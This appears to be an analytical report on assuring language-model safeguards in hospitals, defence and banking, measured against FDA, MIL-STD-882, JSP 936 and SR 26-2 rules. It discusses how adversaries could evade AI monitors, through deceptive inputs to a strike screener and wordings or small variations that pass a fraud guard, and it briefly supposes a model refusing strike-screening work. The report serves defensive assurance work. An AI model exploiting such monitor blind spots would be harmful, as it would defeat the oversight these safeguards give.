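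The completeness scores varied widely even when the developers processed the same notes 500 times with no changes, so they turned to another method. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question from the original notes and again from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the summary scores zero, so this method detects omissions.

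### When the checker counts as a device

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the device rules. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Software has to meet all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose reading.
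- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

None of the conditions mentions language models, so software built on a language model can qualify. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

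Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because many existing policies remain.

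The hospital's checker would probably be a device, because it blocks orders instead of advising someone to reconsider them. The supplier could also sell a version that only advises. It might tell a pharmacist that an order gives methotrexate daily, cite the usual weekly schedule for arthritis, and leave the decision to the pharmacist. Drug interaction checks can fall outside the device rules, according to DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026).

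The advisory version could be just as dangerous as the blocking version, because if pharmacists read only the orders it flags, nobody reviews the ones it misses. The exemption depends on whether a professional can examine the software's recommendations, but there is none to examine when the software misses an order. A hospital that buys the advisory version should therefore ask for the same evidence on missed orders as it would for the blocking version.

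Under British law, whether a product is a medical device also depends on its purpose, not its technology. The MHRA gives the example of an AI agent that is a device because it decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval. A tool that only arranges information from a consultation into a draft order for a clinician to confirm is not a device. A checker that analyses a patient's record and stops treatment on its own is closer to the agent.

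Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, certify their own products, so being a device doesn't guarantee an outside assessment. TORTUS is in Class I, and the checker might currently qualify too, since it neither diagnoses disease nor administers drugs. EU law is stricter and puts software that informs treatment decisions in its highest class if those decisions could cause death. If Britain adopts that rule, the checker could move from the lowest class to the highest.

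### What the supplier would file, and its weakest claim

A supplier that treats the checker as a device would need a set of documents like this:

| Document | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Orders drafted by AI on adult wards, which the checker can hold for a pharmacist |
| Risk file (ISO 14971) | Each kind of dangerous order, the control for it and proof that the control works, plus the risk of delaying urgent treatment |
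| Software records (IEC 62304) | Class C development records, requirements for the bought-in model and its known faults |
| Performance study | Sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, including results for high-risk drugs |
| Change plan | Permitted updates, the tests for each and the results that would block them |
| Monitoring plan | Audits of passed orders and reports of harm |
| Safety case reports in England | One from the supplier (DCB0129) and one from the hospital (DCB0160) |

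Suppose the performance study includes 500 dangerous orders and 10,000 harmless ones. The checker catches 475 of the dangerous orders and passes 9,800 of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.7% to 96.6%, and its specificity is 98%. In the hospital, it would miss about 62 to 133 dangerous orders a year and raise about 20 false alarms a day.

A regulator might accept those results, because the checker would still stop more than 1,690 dangerous orders a year. The supplier could also apply by showing that the checker is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. Neither route would show that the checker lets through at most one dangerous order a year, so the hospital can't use the approval as evidence for its own target.

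The weakest claim in the file is that the checker will perform as well on the wards as it did in the study. The Airlock tests give good reason to doubt it. The supplier could test the claim as TORTUS did, by running the checker on real cases without affecting anyone's care. In a month, the hospital's assistant would draft about 150 dangerous orders. If pharmacists identified all of them and the checker caught every one, the hospital could be 95% confident that the checker would miss no more than about 36 a year.

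## Defence systems

In defence, a named official decides whether to expose people to a known risk and signs the decision. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. That authority can accept even a high risk, but the level of risk has to be recorded. For the two highest levels, a user representative of equal rank to the authority must also agree.

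### Severity and probability

Engineers using MIL-STD-882E give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. The marginal and negligible categories cover smaller injuries and losses. The two grades together give a risk level:

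| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: generally less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

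A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard is gone. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

By this scale, the hospital's target is less strict than it looks. Suppose the medication checker leaks one dangerous order a year, 1% of leaked orders are potentially deadly, and one in five of those kills a patient. The hospital can then expect one death every 500 years, which is a 2% chance of a death over ten years of use. The scale classes a remote chance of a catastrophic outcome as a Serious risk.

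### The level of rigour

The Department of Defense doesn't let engineers grade software by severity and probability alone, because the probability that a software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Instead, they combine severity with how much control the software has. The result is the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (most critical) to 5:

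| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
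| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | None of these | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing required. At index 1, developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

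If developers leave out any of the required work, they record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for someone to accept.

A good test result doesn't change the index. A supplier with 5,470 clean tests has strong evidence for the safety testing but must still provide the analysis of the design and code. The matrix also contains no miss probability, so completing every task wouldn't show how often the software fails.

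The current edition of the system safety standard MIL-STD-882 is 882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023 (U.S. Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023, as listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue). The Pentagon issued the change as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). A working group has since identified 62 gaps in the standard, and a new edition, 882F, will follow only if senior officials approve one. The U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. According to a 2023 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, 882E contains no guidance on AI or machine learning.

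### A language model that screens strike plans

Suppose an automated planning tool proposes air strikes. A language model, the screener, reads each proposal alongside the intelligence reports and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and against whom the military may use force. The screener must block proposals that break those rules. If it fails to block one, civilians could be killed, so the severity is catastrophic.

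In the first arrangement, the screener blocks or releases plans by itself, and released plans go ahead. If nobody can step in afterwards, the screener belongs in control category 1. If separate software still compares each target with a list of protected sites, category 2 may fit better. The index is 1 in both cases, so developers have to analyse the code. They can usefully analyse the program that runs the model, but not the weights. The program manager would therefore record the risk as High, and a senior official would have to decide whether to accept it.

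In the second arrangement, an officer decides on every plan after seeing the screener's verdict. Category 3 fits better than category 4 if the officer and other independent checks could catch what the screener misses. The developer will probably want category 4, which gives an index of 3, but that category covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible harm. Category 3 gives an index of 2, and the risk is Serious if developers can't complete the design analysis. If the officer approves whatever the screener passes, the officer isn't an independent check, and the screener belongs back in category 1 or 2.

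The standard, however, ranks engineered features that interrupt an accident above devices that only warn people. A screener that blocks plans is therefore stronger protection than one that only advises, but it needs more rigorous evidence. A designer could get some of the benefits of each by letting the screener block plans but never release them. An officer would still have to approve each plan that it passes, and would need a second signature to overrule a block.

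### The British route

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-056, issue 8, 2023) requires contractors to produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". An accountable person in the ministry judges whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a risk is intolerable, that person has to reduce it, however great the burden. As in the United States, the contractor doesn't decide whether the risk is acceptable.

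Unlike the American standard, Def Stan 00-056 requires a contractor to set a minimum integrity requirement or a probability of failure for any explicit safety function. The screener is such a function, so its developers might commit to missing at most 1 in 100 proposals that break the rules. Contractors must also use engineering methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its requirements. This rule is useful because a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the UK's Nimrod review showed.

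The ministry's directive on AI, JSP 936, adds more specific duties. The latest published version of its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is version 1.1. The table compares what the three documents ask of a learned component:

| Issue | MIL-STD-882E | Def Stan 00-056 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements that nobody can trace into the model | No special rule, so the analysis may stay incomplete | Give another argument that the model meets them | Show that the training method and data together meet their intent |
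| Testing | In-depth safety testing at index 1 to 3 | Tests where possible, plus a search for counter-evidence | Tests across the intended conditions, at their edges and outside them |
| Updates | Formal acceptance of any increased risk | A revised safety case | Tests of both new and old behaviour |
| Evidence falls short | An official accepts the recorded risk or refuses | The contractor justifies operating the system and reduces the remaining risk | No AI if the uncertainty is too great |

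JSP 936 also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is safe, and that a developer may be able to argue that AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. To make that argument for the screener, the developer would have to measure how many rule-breaking plans legal advisers and officers miss today.

JSP 936's requirement to document the origin of all training and test data may be the hardest to meet with a commercial language model, since suppliers seldom disclose what they trained on. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as an "aiming point" and tells teams that can't yet meet it to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence.

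Some American researchers want something closer to the British approach. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that Pentagon programs organize their evidence under explicit claims, from the origin of the training data to the results of security tests.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

American autonomous weapons also have to comply with Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 edition defined such a weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

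Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but a person doesn't have to approve each shot. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the definition unless the loop includes the decision to activate the weapon.

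The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended must end it or ask the operator. The department also requires technologies that the relevant staff can audit and explain. If a language model is used as a screener, a log of its inputs and verdicts would help with auditing, but the reasons the model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it.

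Whether the directive covers the screener depends on what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. On that view, the planner and the screener together are an autonomous weapon if their plans go ahead without an officer.

The 2023 text of the directive may change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary about the risks of a revision that compresses testing or limits human judgement. Developers have to check which text is in force before basing a safety case on it.

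Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the directive has a separate test for generative AI. The same memorandum orders standard methods for testing and evaluating high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that exhaustive testing is infeasible for such systems, and that evaluators should look at robustness, changing conditions and performance in service instead of accuracy on a fixed test. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable misses.

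### Too few test cases, and an enemy who adapts

Suppose the planner produces 200 proposals a week and 1 in 100 breaks the rules, which gives about 104 rule-breaking proposals a year. The screener would have to catch 299 of these in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, which would take nearly three years of operations. By then, the enemy, the weapons and perhaps the rules will have changed.

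Exercises can supply more cases, but artificial ones may be too easy. An exercise writer might call a building a hospital, while a real intelligence report gives only its coordinates and a number. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than people do, and advises teams to check artificial data with that in mind.

An enemy can also deliberately change the cases the screener sees. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes opponents who try to deceive military AI, perhaps with AI of their own. For example, an enemy who wants to provoke an outrage might transmit military radio traffic from hospitals. At a 1% miss rate, the screener would release about one rule-breaking strike a year. If the deception led to 20 more proposals for rule-breaking strikes a year and the screener missed 40% of them, it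 would release about nine a year in total.

The developer needs a red team to measure how much effort each successful deception takes, because a larger random sample of past proposals wouldn't reveal this weakness. The result won't stay valid for long. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into service, and that contracts don't yet include concrete terms for the monitoring JSP 936 requires.

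### Who controls the safeguard

Armed forces increasingly buy AI from companies that keep control of their models. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company and designated it a supply-chain risk.

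The Pentagon holds that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic wanted assurances about two uses, and the government refused any restrictions.

The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's security argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full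 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

For an assurance case, who can change the safeguard matters more than who was right in law. If the screener runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier could update it overnight, and the test results would no longer apply. MIL-STD-882E requires the government to receive and keep the system configuration on which an official based the decision to accept a risk. That is difficult if the supplier won't hand over the weights.

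Running a fixed copy on a military network would prevent silent updates, but not refusals that the supplier trained into the model. If a screener refused to read strike proposals, every proposal would have to go to an officer. An assessor should treat a supplier's restriction as counter-evidence if the supplier thinks its model is too unreliable for the task, but a moral objection to the task is not evidence about the miss probability.

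If the military controls the screener, a commander under pressure could raise its threshold so that it blocks fewer plans. The safety case should therefore name everyone who can change the screener's weights, prompt or threshold, and require the official who accepted the original risk to approve each change.

British forces face the same problem with foreign suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models when writing contracts, and to check whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining or modifying the AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits can conflict with fast procurement and operational need. A buyer can settle many of these questions before signing, while it can still choose another model.

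## Banks and trading firms

Banks expect their models to make mistakes. A lender knows that some borrowers with good credit scores will default, so it charges enough interest to cover the usual losses and holds capital (its owners' money) to absorb the losses of a bad year. Before relying on a model, the bank validates it and has people outside the development team challenge it. Once the model is in use, analysts compare its predictions with what happens.

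Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares payments, and a guard model has to block the fraudulent ones. Fraudsters attempt 2,000 payments a year of $5,000 each, and the guard misses 1% of them. The bank can expect to lose $100,000 a year on 20 missed payments. If misses are independent, the chance of losing more than $175,000 in a year is less than 1 in 1,000. But if a gang finds a wording that the guard always passes and gets 500 payments through before anyone notices, the bank loses $2.5 million. Banks hold capital mainly for years like that, and a bank can't work out how much it needs from the guard's average miss probability. International rules set the required capital for such losses mainly from a bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses, so a good test result for the guard wouldn't directly lower the requirement.

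The approach works because a bank can refund a stolen payment. The hospital can compensate a family but can't undo a death, so it can't budget for missed overdoses the way a bank budgets for fraud.

### How American banks validate models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on models for the next 15 years. In April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

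The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says this is narrower than the 2011 definition, which didn't require a model to be complex. How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on how much business relies on its output and what the output is for. The agencies also warn that an accurate model can be risky if people use it for the wrong purpose.

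Validation starts with conceptual soundness, for which reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For a fraud model, they might ask why the training data stop before a new type of instant payment was introduced. The agencies accept that theory may be less useful for some models than interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. This makes the review feasible for a neural network, but two models that agree may both miss the same problem.

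Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Fraud teams have an advantage over the hospital here, because customers read their statements and complain about payments they didn't make. Banks therefore learn of many missed frauds within weeks. Nobody complains about a laundered payment, so banks have to look for laundering the model missed.

The agencies also describe "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get problems fixed. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes. If the hospital asked a junior pharmacist to look for defeaters in its safety case but gave them no way to get the checker suspended, the review would fail the last condition. Unlike IEC 61508, SR 26-2 has no scale of required independence. The agencies give more weight to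 the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organization.

A bank should apply the same principles to a model it buys, even if the supplier withholds the code, data or method. According to the Federal Reserve, sound practice is to learn about the model's design and development data, validate the model internally or through an outside party, and keep monitoring its results. A bank could test a supplier's guard model on its own labelled payments without the supplier's help, but it could hardly judge the model's conceptual soundness that way.

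Banks should assess the risk of their models together as well as one by one, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If a bank buys its fraud guard and its credit model from one supplier, a single faulty update could affect both.

### Why many language-model safeguards are out of scope

A footnote to SR 26-2, the third, excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope. Four safeguards that all stop bad payments therefore have a different status:

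| Safeguard | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| A fixed limit of $10,000 per payment | No, because it is a deterministic rule |
| A statistical fraud score | Yes |
| A language model that returns only a probability of fraud | Arguable |
| A general-purpose language model that writes a verdict | No, because it is generative AI |

The third row is arguable because the software uses a generative model as a classifier. A bank could say that the software generates nothing because it only reads the probability of one word. An examiner could answer that the exclusion applies to generative models, whatever they are used for. Switching off sampling doesn't help to classify the fourth safeguard, because a language model with repeatable output still isn't a set of rules.

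The agencies exclude rules from the guidance only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. If analysts based the $10,000 limit on a statistical study of past fraud, the bank may have to consider whether the limit counts as part of a model.

### What banks still have to do

Banks that use generative AI still have to manage its risks. Under the footnote, each bank uses its own risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Other laws apply whatever technology a bank uses, such as the requirement to have an anti-money-laundering programme and an independent audit function to test it.

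The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Five of the banking agencies had made a similar request in March 2021, asking about AI risk management and barriers to adoption, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) suggested that formal guidance would follow the new request. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have published it since.

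The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for the agency's own examiners. Its title uses the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence". The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has to act and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

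According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may also consider whether a bank monitors both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Banks may need to adapt their validation if a model's output varies or its supplier keeps updating it. These points apply well to a guard model, but they don't include a limit on how many misses are acceptable. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

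### Limits that the law requires

Trading firms have to put some fixed limits around their software. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2010 Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would break a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

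Banks must also monitor payments for money laundering, but nobody can list every suspicious pattern in advance, so they have to use judgement, scores and thresholds, and accept that these sometimes fail. A trading limit is much easier to define, so the law can require the broker to block every order that exceeds it.

The American broker Knight Capital had such a limit, but it wasn't connected to anything when the firm's order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Engineers had installed new routing software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function out of use since 2003. On the eighth server, that function started running again, and it kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over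 $460 million, and in 2013 it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

Staff had a chance to stop it before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alarms. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made the old function run there too.

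The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. Assuming these positions built up steadily, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second, without any information about servers, old functions or reused settings.

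A language model would be a poor replacement for a limit like that. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, so a model that took two seconds to check an order would have been about 3,000 trades behind when it finished the first one. A broker would also struggle to claim exclusive control of a model that a supplier hosts and can change overnight. The model could be more useful alongside the limit, to flag orders that are small enough to pass individually but together suggest market manipulation.

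The bank with the payment agent can reduce its losses from a blind spot by limiting payments. Suppose the gang's 500 payments go to new recipients over five days, totaling $500,000 a day. If the bank caps the agent's total payments to new recipients at $100,000 a day, the gang can take at most $500,000 instead of $2.5 million, even if the guard misses every payment. A limit of $10,000 on each payment wouldn't have stopped any of them. The daily cap will also delay some legitimate payments, so the bank has to set it with ordinary business in mind.

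### Sampling below the alert threshold

Anti-money-laundering teams have an established way to look for suspicious payments that their software missed. The software scores each payment and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Investigators read the alerts and a random sample of payments that scored just below the threshold. If many of the sampled payments are suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold.

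Suppose a bank scores a million payments a month and sets its threshold at 0.50. Investigators find 300 suspicious payments among 2,000 alerts, and then sample the rest:

| Score | Payments | Sampled | Suspicious in the sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 7,000 | 350 | 2 | 40 |
| Below 0.30 | 988,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the top band, the estimate is 6/300 × 3,000 = 60. The software seems to have caught 300 of 400 suspicious payments, which gives a miss probability of 25%.

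The sample is most useful for choosing the threshold. If the bank lowers it to 0.40, investigators have to read 3,000 more alerts a month to find about 60 more suspicious payments, or one in 50, compared with about one in seven among the existing alerts. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 60 is 22 to 129, so the bank might take a larger sample before hiring more investigators.

The 25% miss probability is much less reliable because of the bottom band. A sample of 1,000 with no suspicious payments shows only that fewer than 0.3% of the band is suspicious. The band has 988,000 payments, so it could contain up to about 2,960 misses, and the true miss probability could be about 91%. To show that the band contains fewer than 100 misses, investigators would have to read nearly 30,000 payments without finding a suspicious one. At 20 minutes each, that would take almost 10,000 hours.

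The method also depends on the investigators' judgment, because a bank seldom learns whether a payment was criminal. Investigators should read the sampled payments without knowing the scores, since someone who knows that a payment raised no alert may look at it less carefully.

A guard model that gives only a verdict has no threshold to sample below. If the model gives a score, a launderer can test small variations to look for payments that score close to zero.

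Sampling works better if a language model comes later in the process, because the earlier software has already removed most of the harmless payments and investigators learn more from each one they read. Suppose the model reads the 2,000 alerts and closes 1,500 as harmless. If investigators read a random 300 of the closed alerts and find nothing suspicious, the bank can be 95% confident that the model wrongly closed no more than about 15. That is at most about 5% of the suspicious payments among the alerts, and the check takes 100 hours.

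### Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom

Some other supervisors include generative AI in what they ask of banks and brokers:

| Supervisor | Text | What it means for a language-model safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Proposed guidelines on AI risk management, November 2025 | Firms list their AI, including generative AI and agents, rate how much depends on each use, and apply controls from testing to monitoring |
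| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular on generative AI and consumer protection, August 2024 | At this early stage, people keep control of decisions in services for customers |
| Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission | Circular on generative AI language models, November 2024 | For high-risk uses, firms validate the model, test it with varied prompts and have a person review its output |
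| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024 | The definition of a model includes qualitative output, so it can cover a written verdict |

The Hong Kong securities regulator's test with varied prompts comes closest to a specific test for a guard model. It could reveal that a guard blocks "send the full balance today" but allows the same request when it is worded more politely. The regulator's main examples of high-risk use are investment recommendations, advice and research, so a firm would have to apply the test to a payment guard by analogy.

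The British regulator also treats rule-based methods differently from its American counterparts. It asks banks to consider applying parts of their model controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these don't count as models. That seems sensible after what happened at Knight. The regulator's statement applies to banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models, so it doesn't cover many smaller banks.

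None of these texts sets a maximum miss probability. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### Freedom or exposure

An American bank might see the exclusion as permission to use a language-model safeguard however it likes. It doesn't have to put the model through a validation process designed for credit scores, and supervisors won't criticize it for ignoring guidance that doesn't apply. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wants to reduce oversight requirements for smaller institutions, according to *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026).

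However, the exclusion makes only a limited difference, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies can act against any bank for unsafe practices, but a bank with a conventional fraud score can show that it followed their own description of sound practice, which doesn't cover language models. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks.

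Bank supervisors already raise AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), and Anand and colleagues report that they ask whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers. A small bank not covered by the federal guidance may therefore still have to explain its guard model to a state examiner.

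Rules could also become stricter after a bank has built its system. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Proposed guidance on suppliers is open for comment, and the agencies extended the deadline in November (the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

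Banks also risk private lawsuits. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, but a bank should check whether its policy covers a payment that its guard model wrongly allowed.

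The argument that a bank is exposed is stronger, at least for a safeguard that can let large losses through. A bank can reduce its exposure by treating its guard model as if SR 26-2 applied, which costs little if the bank already validates other models. For the payment guard, that would mean testing it on the bank's own fraud cases before use, letting someone outside the project suspend it, and recording why the bank thinks it can afford the fraud the guard misses.
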